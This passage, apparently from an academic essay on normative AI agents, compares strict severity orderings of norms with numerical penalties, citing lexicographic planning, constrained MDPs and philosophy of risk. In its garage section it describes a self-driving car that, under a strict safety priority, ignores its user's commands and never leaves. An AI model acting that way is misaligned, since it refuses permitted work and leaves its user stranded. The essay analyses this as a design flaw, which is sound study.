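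Voorhoeve's principle can lead to a similar circle if neighbouring harms on the ladder are relevant to each other and distant ones aren't. Its supporters can reply that it is a rule for choosing between the available options, not a ranking of outcomes. That may be enough for a rescuer with two options, but a planner that has to compare thousands of policies needs some way to sort them.

A severity order takes the first option by putting a sharp break between every pair of norms that the designer ranks. Ranking all six offences on the ladder creates five breaks between neighbours. One shoplifting is worse than any amount of littering, and one burglary is worse than any amount of shoplifting. Norcross calls it "wildly implausible" that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. A complete severity order implies a similar claim about each pair of neighbouring offences.

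The designer can avoid most of this by ranking only offences that are far apart, such as three rungs. Murder then outranks burglary but not robbery. This partial order is consistent, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one burglary to one robbery. A severity order can't express both that one robbery is worse than one burglary and that 20 burglaries are worse than one robbery.

Priority levels with weights can let many small violations outweigh a graver one on the same level, but never one on a higher level. If murder and maiming are on the top level, and the other four offences share a lower level with suitable weights, the only break is between maiming and robbery, where no number of robberies can outweigh one maiming. The designer still has to defend that break, but defending one is much easier than defending the five that would exist if each offence had its own level.

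### What Kagan called the additive fallacy

For the phrase "additive fallacies", Gasparini and colleagues cite Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988), which is about a different kind of adding.

Kagan objected to a style of argument that compares two cases differing in a single feature. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) explains his objection using the most famous example, which comes from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he is dead. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels infers that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter here, so it can't matter in euthanasia either.

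The inference works only if killing makes the same moral difference in every case. Kagan called this assumption a fallacy, because how much one feature contributes may depend on the others. Brown gives an example based on Kant, for whom happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. On this view, happiness does not add a fixed amount of value.

Kagan's objection partly supports Gasparini and colleagues, because a scalar penalty adds a fixed amount whatever other norms the agent breaks. But Kagan wasn't discussing whether many separate offences can outweigh a graver one, and his objection doesn't show that they can't. If contributions depend on context, minor violations may be much worse together than the sum of their penalties, which would make it easier for them to outweigh a grave one.

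If Kagan is right, there is reason to doubt the severity order too. The violation-set order ignores O1 when it compares {O1, O5} with {O1, O2}, which assumes that breaking O1 doesn't affect how breaking O5 compares with breaking O2. Brown calls this kind of condition separability. The Kantian example violates its simplest version, because whether happiness is an improvement depends on the person's character.

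Brown also thinks that the fallacy is narrower than its name suggests. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then the value of X would have to be twice itself, because "X and X" is just X, and everything would have a value of zero. Once the parts are defined so that they don't overlap, Brown argues, additivity places hardly any limits on the values of complete states. A designer who adds a special penalty for a drone that is both exposed and off its post is doing something similar. But Brown assumes that values are numbers on a common scale, and someone who thinks that no amount of littering can equal a murder may deny that.

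Gasparini and colleagues therefore assume what they need to show when they call it a fallacy to add up lesser violations. Norcross may be wrong about headaches and deaths, but he argues from stated premises, and anyone who rejects his conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### How courts sentence many offences

Courts regularly decide how seriously to treat a long list of minor offences. English judges apply the totality principle, often by letting sentences run at the same time when the offences arise from one incident.

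The federal sentencing guidelines in the United States turn this into arithmetic. Each offence has a level, and a higher level means a longer sentence. For offences that the guidelines treat as separate, such as robberies of different people, a court does the following:

1. Take the offence with the highest level and count it as one unit.
2. Add one unit for each other offence that is equally serious or up to four levels lower.
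3. Add half a unit for each offence that is five to eight levels lower.
4. Ignore any offence that is nine or more levels lower.
5. Raise the highest level according to the total number of units, by at most five levels.

A basic robbery has level 20, which means 33 to 41 months in prison for someone with little or no criminal record. Six such robberies together have level 25, or 57 to 71 months, and sixty have the same level. First-degree murder has level 43, which means life. No number of basic robberies reaches that level, and adding robberies to a murder doesn't raise it. Step 4 is close to Voorhoeve's idea of relevance, since an offence counts only if it is near enough in seriousness to the gravest one.

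For thefts, the same guidelines have the court add together the money lost, so a thief whose many small thefts total $10 million has a higher offence level than someone who committed one robbery. American federal law therefore allows lesser offences to outweigh a more serious one when they share a common measure, and limits their combined effect when they don't. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge who thinks sixty robberies deserve more than 71 months can impose a longer sentence.

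The sentencing discount for multiple offences is some evidence that lawyers find simple addition unsatisfactory. But a sentence depends on mercy, the offender's guilt and the length of a human life as well as on the harm done. A judge who gives a burglar less than 20 times the usual sentence for 20 burglaries may still think that the burglaries did 20 times as much harm. An agent choosing what to do has to consider the harm, and a discount that protects offenders from crushing sentences doesn't justify giving less weight to the harm done to the twentieth victim.

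### Do judgements of seriousness add up?

In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang took the opposite approach from the sentencing guidelines. They asked police officers, juvenile court judges and students to rate descriptions of offences, and built an index from the ratings. A death scores 26, an injury that puts someone in hospital scores 7, and a theft of $10 or less scores 1. The index adds these scores, so 26 petty thefts score the same as one death. But people rated the offences singly, so their ratings can't show that anyone would accept this total.

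Their data on theft give a reason for doubt. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that the rated seriousness of a theft rose with roughly the 0.17 power of the amount stolen, so a theft has to be about 60 times larger to seem twice as serious. If the ratings are added up, one theft of $6,000 counts as much as two thefts of $100. Sixty thefts of $100 take the same amount of money but count thirty times as much as the single large theft.

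In 1977, the National Survey of Crime Severity asked about 60,000 Americans to rate offences. A bomb in a public building that kills one person scored about 44, and one that kills 20 people scored about 72. If severity rose in proportion to deaths, the second bomb would have scored about 880. An agent that used these scores as penalties would make the terrible choice of letting one bomb kill 20 people rather than letting two bombs kill one person each, since the two smaller bombs would score about 88 together. Respondents may have been rating the bomber's wickedness or avoiding very large numbers. Either way, the scores make poor penalties, and they don't mean that 20 deaths are less than twice as bad as one.

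People seem to share an order of severity. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, the psychologist Bertram Malle asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank 23 terms by how strongly they express a community's prohibition of an action, and asked others to rank terms of prescription in the same way. They broadly agreed that "frowned upon" is weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden". In a second study, other people rated many of the same terms on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated with the average rankings at 0.98 for both prohibitions and prescriptions. So if a designer wants to put norms in order, it may not matter much whether people rate or rank them. But the participants judged words rather than offences, and Malle did not ask them how many "frowned upon" actions were as bad as a "forbidden" one.

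An experiment published in 2017 used response times to study how people compare offences. One group established the relative severity of 20 moral violations, and a second group judged which was worse in every possible pair. People answered faster when the two violations were further apart in severity, which is called a distance effect. They also answered faster when the question matched the violations' end of the scale, as when people pick the larger of two large things, which is called a semantic congruity effect. Both effects also appear when people compare sizes or numbers. The researchers concluded that people represent moral severity much like other continuous magnitudes.

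This fits a single scale of severity better than a few separate categories, but it doesn't show that severities add up. Temperature is also continuous, yet mixing two cups of water at 40 °C doesn't produce water at 80 °C. The experiment compared violations only one against one, so it didn't test whether many small ones outweigh a grave one. Even if people did add severities, an agent might be wrong to do the same.

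## Whether large enough weights can reproduce an ordering

Large enough penalties can reproduce a severity ordering if the designer knows the environment and how long the agent will run. For example, the designer can ensure that no amount of littering outweighs a murder by making the penalty for murder larger than the total penalty for all the littering the agent could commit. This no longer works if the environment can change, or if the designer wants to leave some violations unranked.

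### Three histories

The simplest way to turn an ordering into penalties is to use each state's severity level as its penalty, so a state on level 6 has a penalty of 6. Gasparini and colleagues reject this idea with an example of three histories, each passing through three states.

| History | Levels visited | Score using level numbers | Score using powers of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 6, 1 | −8 | −256 |
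| h2 | 4, 4, 1 | −9 | −32 |
| h3 | 4, 3, 3 | −10 | −24 |

On the harbour's 15 levels, h1 has one step in which the team reports a boat instead of intercepting it. In h2, nobody watches the area for two steps. In h3, nobody watches for one step, and then the helicopter takes over for two steps while the drone is exposed and off its post.

An agent that follows the ordering compares the worst levels first. Only h1 reaches level 6, so it is the worst history. h2 visits level 4 twice and h3 visits it once, so h3 is the best. Using the level numbers as penalties reverses this order. Setting the penalty for full obedience to zero changes the scores of h1, h2 and h3 to −5, −6 and −7, so the order is still reversed. The penalties are too close together, since one state on level 6 now has a penalty of 5, the same as one state on level 4 and one on level 3 combined.

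### Powers of a base

The designer can fix this by making the penalty for each level many times larger than the penalty for the level below. Full obedience has a penalty of 0, a state on level 2 has a penalty of 1, a state on level 3 has a penalty of b, a state on level 4 has a penalty of b², and so on. For histories with three steps, b = 4 is large enough, because three states on one level have a smaller total penalty than one state on the next. The last column of the table shows the totals, which are 4⁴ = 256 for h1, 2 × 4² = 32 for h2, and 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 for h3, so h3 is now the best and h1 the worst. Each total can be written in base 4, with each digit counting the visits to one level.

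For histories of up to H steps, a base of H + 1 always works. Gasparini and colleagues ran their simulations for 20 steps, so the harbour example needs a base of 21. A base of 20 would be too small, since 20 steps on one level would tie with a single step on the next.

The harbour has 14 levels below full obedience, so the weight of the worst one is 21¹³, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Most numerical software uses double-precision arithmetic, which represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Near 1.5 × 10¹⁷, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart. Once a total includes one state on level 15, a program can add 19 states on level 2, one at a time, without changing the total. The agent then has no reason to avoid minor violations after a grave one. Comparing only the worst violation in each set has the same drawback.

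Better arithmetic solves this problem. A 64-bit integer can hold any total that the harbour produces in 20 steps, and exact fractions can handle probabilities, although they are slower. Runs of unknown length are harder to handle. A run of 1,000 steps needs a base of 1,001 and a top weight of about 10³⁹. If runs can be any length, no base b is large enough, because b violations on one level carry the same total penalty as one violation on the next.

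### Rewards that contain a vanishing quantity

Gasparini and colleagues avoid choosing a base by using a method from Bonet and Pearl's *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (2013) for planning with only roughly known probabilities and costs. The method writes these quantities using polynomials in ε, a very small positive quantity of unknown size. In comparisons, even a million times ε is less than 1, and a million times ε² is less than ε.

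If the highest level is L, a state on level i gets a reward of −ε^(L−i). In the three histories L is 6, so a state on level 6 costs 1, one on level 4 costs ε², one on level 3 costs ε³ and one on level 1 costs ε⁵. To add rewards, we add the coefficients of each power separately:

- h1: −1 − 2ε⁵
- h2: −2ε² − ε⁵
- h3: −ε² − 2ε³

To compare two histories, we subtract one from the other and look at the sign of the remaining term with the lowest power of ε. Subtracting h2 from h1 gives −1 + 2ε² − ε⁵. The first term is negative, so h1 is worse. Subtracting h3 from h2 gives −ε² + 2ε³ − ε⁵, so h2 is worse than h3. The coefficients are the numbers of visits to each level, so this arithmetic compares the histories lexicographically.

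It is also closely related to using a large base. Bonet and Pearl build on a rule by Wilson, under which one polynomial is larger than another if it is larger for every small enough ordinary value of ε. In effect, ε is 1/b for a base b that is always large enough. How small ε must be depends on the options. For these three histories, ε = 0.5 is small enough, and the scores are about −1.06, −0.53 and −0.5. With ε = 0.7, h2 scores −1.15 and h3 scores −1.18, so h3 gets the lower score even though it is the better history.

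Bonet and Pearl explain why planning fails if the planner records only the lowest power of ε in each cost and drops the coefficients. Two costs of order ε add up to another cost of order ε, so totals don't grow as costs accumulate. Nearly every state then ends up with the same value, and the planner can't tell good actions from bad ones. If the planner instead keeps the whole polynomials and discounts future costs, it can use value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that may follow. Bonet and Pearl prove that value iteration then finds the best stationary policy, meaning the best policy among those that always choose the same action in the same state.

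They also allow probabilities to contain ε, so that an unlikely event has probability ε and a likely one 1 − ε. An unlikely disaster with a loss of 1 then has an expected loss of ε, the same as a certain loss of ε, so an agent can trade one against the other. Gasparini and colleagues use only ordinary numbers as probabilities, so a 0.001 chance of reaching level 6 still outweighs any number of states on level 4.

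### When a finite weight is enough

In many problems, a finite base is enough. In their paper on Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues cite a result that Sherali and Soyster published in 1983. If a solution is lexicographically best, it also maximises a weighted sum in which the least important objective has weight 1, the next b, the next b², and so on, for every base b at or above some threshold b₀. Stef Tijs proved a related result in 2006 for polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and a finite number of corners.

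A finite weight can work because of the corners. In a finite planning problem, the expected numbers of violations under all possible policies form a shape of this kind, and any weighted sum reaches its best value at a corner. A corner that is lexicographically worse than the best one falls short on the first criterion where they differ. There are finitely many corners, so there is a smallest shortfall, and the designer can make the weights large enough that even this shortfall outweighs everything the agent could gain on less important criteria.

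This argument doesn't work for smooth trade-offs. Suppose a car can save √r minutes by accepting an extra collision risk of r, and a collision counts as a loss of w minutes. The car does best at r = 1/(4w²), which is a risk of one in four million when w = 1,000. A larger w makes the risk smaller but never zero, whereas a car that puts safety strictly first would accept no extra risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the same difference with a route past a danger zone. The penalty method produces a path that cuts through the zone to save distance, while lexicographic optimisation produces one that goes around it.

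Even when a finite weight exists, it depends on the probabilities in the environment. In the drone's choice, intercepting has a total penalty of 2, and staying on watch has a probability r of losing the boat. If w is the combined penalty for losing the boat, the drone intercepts when w is greater than 2/r.

| Chance of losing the boat (r) | Smallest w must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
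| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Suppose a designer knows that r is at least 0.01 whenever it isn't zero, and sets w to 1,000. The drone then chooses as it would under the severity order. If a faster helicopter arrives and lowers r to 0.001, the drone stays on watch under the penalties, but the severity order still sends it to intercept. The designer could raise w again, but for any finite w there is some smaller risk at which the two methods disagree.

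The base of 21 has the same weakness. It ensures that 20 steps on one level never outweigh a step on the next, but it doesn't preserve the ordering when the worse state is unlikely. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a single state on level 15 has only 0.21 times the expected penalty of a guaranteed state on level 14, so an agent with these weights would risk the level 15 state to avoid the level 14 one.

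### Computing weights from a priority order

Tijs's proof doesn't show how to find a suitable base, and Gasparini and colleagues accept that planning with a large number in place of 1/ε only approximates the ordering. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, from the 2025 IJCAI conference, Neufeld and colleagues present a way to compute suitable weights for small environments. The restraining bolt described earlier subtracts a penalty that the designer has chosen by trial and error. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and a program works out the penalties:

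1. The designer writes down what counts as a violation of each norm and ranks the norms from most to least important.
2. The program gives each norm its own score, which falls by 1 with every violation, and keeps the ordinary reward as a further score with a weight of 1.
3. It computes the expected scores of every policy that would be the best for some choice of positive weights.
4. From these, it selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, using the second norm to break ties, then the third, and so on.
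5. It finds the weights with the smallest total that make this policy beat all the others.
6. The agent trains with these weights as penalties.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy of the kind selected in step 4 always exists, even if the norms conflict, and that any policy optimal under the computed weights respects the priority order. Both results concern optimal policies, so an agent that hasn't finished learning may still break the order. The method needs a complete ranking of the norms, although Neufeld and colleagues think it can be extended to some partial orders.

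They tested it on the merchant who collects resources and sells them at a market. In the first test, the merchant's top priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to avoid dangerous areas, but every route passes through one. An agent trained only to avoid danger circles near its home until time runs out. With both norms in that order, the merchant goes through the first dangerous area and avoids a second one, even though it would find more resources there.

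The computed weights are 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant earns its reward at the market, so a small penalty is enough to make it go there, while the resources in the dangerous areas give it a reason to break the other norm. Anyone who read these penalties as measures of severity would get the ranking backwards. If the market stopped paying for goods, 15.5 might not be enough to make the merchant go there, even though the priority order would be the same.

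The second test reuses the earlier pair of norms about avoiding dangerous areas and handing over goods when attacked there, but this time the environment forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market. The weights are 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods. Each is a little over half the penalty that the researchers chose by hand for the earlier version, 5 and 120 respectively. The weight for avoiding danger was about 20 times larger in the first test, although the norm is the same.

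In the third test, the rules change while the merchant is travelling. The merchant is banned from taking wood, but after 15 steps it may take some if it has none. The ban has a weight of 88.1, which the permission cancels. The merchant passes the first tree, takes wood from the second, and then obeys the ban again. Because the agent learns separate estimates for each norm, the designer can suspend a norm without retraining the agent. The weights may need adjusting, but the program doesn't have to repeat step 3, which takes the most computation.

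Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the number of policies that are best for some weights can grow exponentially with the number of states. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, the upper limit is 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The automata that track violations multiply the number of states. For the two norms in the first test, the computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed a machine with far more memory than the laptop used for the other experiments. Neufeld and colleagues report the memory only as less than 256 GB, so the figure could be much lower.

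The computed weights aren't the only ones that work. For their later paper, Neufeld and colleagues returned to the merchant and searched for weights by training agents with different penalties and scoring the results. They found different weights that produced the same policy. Either set of weights will do for designers who only care about behaviour in that environment, but we can't infer from that behaviour how severe each violation is.

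### What a single number cannot represent

So far, the designer has had a particular list of options or a particular environment. It is harder to assign a number to each possible policy so that the numbers always agree with a lexicographic comparison. In 1954, Gérard Debreu gave the classic argument that this is impossible.

Each policy has a probability p of a grave violation and an expected number q of minor ones. A policy with a lower p is always better, and if two policies have the same p, the one with the lower q is better. Suppose some function gives every pair (p, q) a real number, with higher numbers for better policies. For any p, the policy with q = 0 gets a higher number than the one with q = 1, and the gap between the two numbers contains at least one fraction. The gaps for different values of p can't overlap, because every policy with a lower p is better than every policy with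 a higher p, so each value of p has a different fraction in its gap. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such function exists.

This is consistent with the results of Sherali and Soyster and of Tijs, which concern the best option in a given problem. Debreu's argument requires the numbers to separate all possible pairs at once, and an ordinary planning problem never has that many corners.

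Shakerinava and colleagues show how to represent each outcome's utility with two numbers instead of one. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. They keep all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity, which they require only for safe lotteries. Under these assumptions, the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The agent first compares policies by their probability of safety, and considers expected utility only if these probabilities are equal.

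They also extend this to agents that collect rewards over time, assuming that past events don't change the agent's preferences about the future. If the agent discounts future rewards, some stationary policy with no random choices is best from every starting state. This also holds for agents with a single reward, but not always for agents that maximise reward subject to a limit on risk, which may have to choose actions at random. A designer can therefore give up continuity without losing this property. But Shakerinava and colleagues admit that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

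They keep the completeness axiom, so their pairs of numbers still rank any two policies. A severity order can leave two violations unranked relative to each other. Assigning each violation a single numerical penalty can't represent this, because two penalties are either equal or one is larger.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that never contradicts them. If the agent prefers A to B, A gets the higher number, but A may also get the higher number when the two are incomparable. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to recover the preferences completely from a set of utility functions. A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected value. If some functions give A a higher expected value and others give B a higher one, A and B are incomparable.

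The harbour's severity order needs only two sets of penalties:

| Violation | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| O3: nobody intercepts the boat | 16 | 8 |
| O4: nobody reports it either | 8 | 16 |
| O2: the helicopter doesn't take over the watch | 4 | 4 |
| O1: the drone doesn't watch | 2 | 1 |
| O5: the drone reveals its location | 1 | 2 |

One violation set is better than another if its total penalty is lower on both schedules. {O1, O5} has a total penalty of 3 on each, while {O3} has 16 on one and 8 on the other, so {O1, O5} is better. {O1} has a lower penalty than {O5} on the second schedule but a higher one on the first, so neither is better. Powers of two are large enough weights because a violation set contains each norm only once.

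The same construction works for any severity order over a finite number of norms. Each schedule ranks all the norms without reversing any of the designer's rankings, and gives them powers of two as penalties. If A is better than B in the violation-set order, then in every schedule the highest-ranked violation on which they differ is in B, so B gets the larger total penalty. If A isn't better and the two sets differ, then A contains some violation x that B lacks, and no violation found only in B is graver than x. A schedule that ranks x above every other norm that isn't graver than x will give A the larger total. One schedule for each norm is therefore always enough to reproduce the order, and fewer are enough for the harbour.

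So a severity order over violation sets is equivalent to a group of penalty schemes, where one set counts as better only if every scheme ranks it higher. This equivalence doesn't extend to uncertain outcomes. Every scheme has finite weights, so under each of them a small enough chance of losing the boat is worth taking to keep the drone hidden and at its post. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also keep a form of continuity, so the functions in their sets allow such trades as well.

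The agent must still choose an action when the schedules disagree, so the designer could average them, which gives 12 for O3 and O4, 4 for O2, and 1.5 for O1 and O5. The average never reverses a ranking on which both schedules agree, but it ranks O1 and O5 as equally bad, which the designer never specified.

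## What to do when a grave violation is only probable

A severity order ranks outcomes, but the drone has to choose between policies that may each lead to several outcomes. The order settles only some of these choices. Suppose it ranks full obedience above {O1, O5}, and {O1, O5} above {O3, O4}. A policy with a 1% chance of {O3, O4} and full obedience otherwise is then better than one with a 2% chance. But the order doesn't determine whether the policy with the 1% chance is better or worse than one that leads to {O1, O5} for certain. Two agents can agree on the ranking of every outcome and still disagree about this choice, so the designer has to add a rule for handling risk.

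Gasparini and colleagues compare policies by the expected number of steps that the team spends on each severity level, starting with the worst, so any extra chance of the gravest violation decides the choice. If one policy has a 1% chance of a single step on level 15 and another has a 1.0001% chance, the agent picks the first, even if this means breaking lesser norms at every other step of the mission.

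### The car that stays in the garage

This is why the self-driving car that Neufeld and colleagues describe never leaves its garage. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car ignores its user's commands and all its less important norms.

The car would stay in the garage even if a neighbour's van had a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it there, because driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of collision. A designer could rewrite the top norm to cover any harm to the user, since a stranded user may set off in an older and less safe car. Driving might then be the safest policy, but the car would still take a ten-hour detour to reduce the risk of harm by one in a billion.

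An agent with finite weights will leave the garage if the risk of a collision is low enough. Suppose a collision has a weight of 10,000 and leaving the user stranded has a weight of 1. The car sets out whenever the risk of a collision is below 1 in 10,000. If staying at home would break 20 norms of weight 1 instead of one, the car accepts any risk below 1 in 500.

Over 10,000 trips, each with a risk just below 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%, and the expected number is almost one. The weights imply that 10,000 completed journeys justify this risk. Someone who disagrees should give a collision a larger weight.

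### How certain must a wrong be?

Philosophers have had much the same argument about absolute prohibitions, which forbid an act whatever good it would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose killing him is permissible if he is doing this deliberately, but absolutely forbidden if he is not. Nobody knows whether it is deliberate, so anyone who accepts the prohibition has to decide how likely his innocence must be for the prohibition to apply.

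Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every way of applying an absolute prohibition to uncertain violations has unacceptable consequences. If the prohibition forbids any action that has some chance of violating it, an absolute duty to keep promises rules out every action, because anything you do might break a promise you made years ago and forgot. If it forbids only actions that are certain to violate it, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain.

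That leaves a limit somewhere in between. Suppose an act is absolutely forbidden if the chance that it kills an innocent person is above 5%, and permissible below that if it does enough good. Two independent acts that each carry a 3% risk and do enough good are then each permissible on their own. But the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, so doing both is forbidden.

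This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. In one of his examples, cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off. The two 3% risks don't interfere in this way.

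### Counting risks together

One possible reply is that the acts aren't morally independent, because they count against the same limit on total risk. An agent that has already taken one 3% risk may take less than 3% more.

Huemer replies that this fails when there are many acts. Suppose the limit is 5% and courts convict a defendant only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. If every conviction carries close to that risk, the combined risk of punishing an innocent person exceeds 5% after about 1,026 convictions, and courts will punish about 50 innocent people in a million convictions. A limit on the combined risk would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

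The standard of proof also depends on whose acts count toward the allowance. If each juror has a separate allowance, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need to be 99% sure in the next trial, while a new juror needs to be only 95% sure. If all jurors share one allowance, every conviction anywhere in the country raises the standard.

A limit on the risk to each person avoids some of these results. A court system can be almost certain to punish somebody innocent this year without exposing any particular person to a large risk. But Huemer describes a soldier in a just war who can end it in either of two ways, both of which save many more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Under a limit of 10% per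 person, he may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

Another possibility is to forbid only intentional harm, on the theory that people can at least be certain of their own intentions. Huemer doubts that this helps, because someone who intentionally shoots the skier can be certain of that intention and still not know whether the skier is innocent.

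Huemer recommends giving every moral reason a finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability that the reason applies, as a designer does with scalar penalties. He thinks the weights for justice and individual rights can still be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

### Priorities within decision theory

Defenders of strict priorities have tried to answer this critique using decision theory. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of theories that don't judge acts solely by their consequences, although some fit less easily. Strict priority is one of the harder cases, because if each headache adds the same loss and no number of headaches may outweigh a death, the loss from a death has to be infinite.

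In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith shows why assigning an infinite loss to an outcome is a poor way to make avoiding it an absolute priority. A doctor has to choose between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but may themselves kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and one in 100 million. An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three medicines have the same expected value, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. A programmer who sets an infinite penalty for a grave violation has the same problem. If each outcome instead has a list of two numbers, the first for deaths and the second for headaches, the doctor picks the safest medicine. But this approach still makes it wrong to drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, because the drive might kill somebody.

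Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can deal with risk using ordinary expected utility. Smith describes one way, in which each further headache adds less to the total badness. If the first counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2. Now suppose a death counts as two million. No number of headaches can outweigh a risk of death of one in a million or more, but enough headaches outweigh any smaller risk. The agent therefore gives strict priority to avoiding death when it is likely enough, but can still drive to the pharmacy to relieve enough headaches.

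Smith objects that this values some people's wellbeing less than others'. With these figures, the tenth person's headache counts 1/512 as much as the first person's. An agent that treated minor violations this way would soon have hardly any reason to avoid another. A slower decline would only postpone this.

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) proposes a different remedy, which Smith develops further. The agent leaves out any outcome whose probability is below some small threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then applies the strict priority. If the drive to the pharmacy has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody, and the threshold is one in 50 million, the agent may ignore the risk and relieve the headache.

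Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold works only if the model describes outcomes at a suitable level of detail. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the chance of a collision is one in 100,000, so the agent takes the collision into account. If a programmer then replaces "collision" with 100 equally likely kinds of collision, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent ignores them all. The same thing can happen to good outcomes. If someone picks a pill at random from a pile of 100 million, of which one is poisonous, and the model lists each pill separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and the agent ignores them all.

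Smith recognises that thresholds of this kind could make the whole framework untenable, and suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than those that are improbable. A designer who did this would need a measure of abnormality as well as a model of the probabilities. In a later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a series of possibility and impossibility results for theories with moral constraints, and argues that the debate has conflated several kinds of theory. Strict priorities may still be able to handle risk, but the available solutions all require the designer to specify something beyond the priorities themselves.

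### Slack

Engineers usually deal with the garage problem by relaxing the ordering. In 2015, Kyle Wray, Shlomo Zilberstein and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib introduced a planner that compares policies lexicographically but allows some slack. It first finds the best achievable value on the most important criterion, then keeps every action that falls short of that value by no more than the slack, and uses the next criterion to choose among them.

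Suppose the car has four options, and the designer allows a slack of two collisions per million trips.

| Option | Expected collisions per million trips | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | never arrives |
| Back roads | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Main road | 1.5 | 20 minutes |
| Fast road | 2.8 | 15 minutes |

The best achievable figure is zero, so the car may choose anything up to two. It takes the main road.

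With slack, removing an option that the car would never have chosen can change its choice between two roads. Suppose the car is already out and can't go back to the garage. The best achievable figure is now one, so the car may choose anything up to three, and it takes the fast road. A finite penalty per collision avoids this, because it gives each road a value that doesn't depend on the other options.

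Slack can also accumulate, so a car that gives up a little safety at each of 1,000 decisions may give up a lot over a whole journey. Wray and colleagues therefore set the slack for a single decision by multiplying the slack for the whole run by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overall slack of 1 becomes 0.01 per decision, and the discounted losses add up to at most 1. In a follow-up paper with Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein reported that their algorithm performs well in practice but may not offer guarantees as strong as planning with hard limits does.

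### Hard limits on expected violations

A constrained decision process is a planning problem in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping some other expected quantity within an upper limit. That quantity can be the number of times the agent violates a norm, and each norm can have its own limit. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard text. For problems of moderate size, a planner can find the best policy by linear programming, because the expected reward and the expected number of violations both depend linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

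The best policy may be partly random. If the limit is two collisions per million trips, always taking the fast road would exceed it, while always taking the main road would keep the car below the limit. The car does best by taking the fast road on about 38% of trips, chosen at random, and the main road on the rest. The average journey then takes about 18 minutes, and the collision rate exactly meets the limit.

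A designer who sets a hard limit on collision risk also sets a numerical penalty for collisions, probably without working it out. Moving from the main road to the fast road saves five minutes and adds 1.3 collisions per million trips. With a penalty of about 3.8 million minutes per collision, the two roads score equally, and the mixture is as good as any other policy.

The limit applies to a whole policy, which settles the case of the two 3% risks. Taking both gives an expected 0.06 violations, so an agent with a limit of 0.05 may take one of them but not both. This is the shared allowance that Huemer rejects. It is more reasonable for a drone on a 20-step mission than for a country's courts, but somebody still has to decide what period the limit covers and which agents share it. If the limit is two collisions per million trips and a million cars each make one trip a day at that limit, there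 will be about two collisions every day.

Below the limit, the car also will not reduce its risk further if doing so takes any extra time. And if every policy exceeds the limit, the problem has no solution, so the designer needs another rule for cases where a violation is unavoidable.

### Pac-Man with six sets of norms

Neufeld and colleagues presented their own remedy, a weakened ordering, at the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation and reasoning. They tested it on Pac-Man in a small maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts that wander at random, and two power pellets that temporarily make the ghosts edible. The player wins by eating all the food and loses by touching a ghost that isn't edible.

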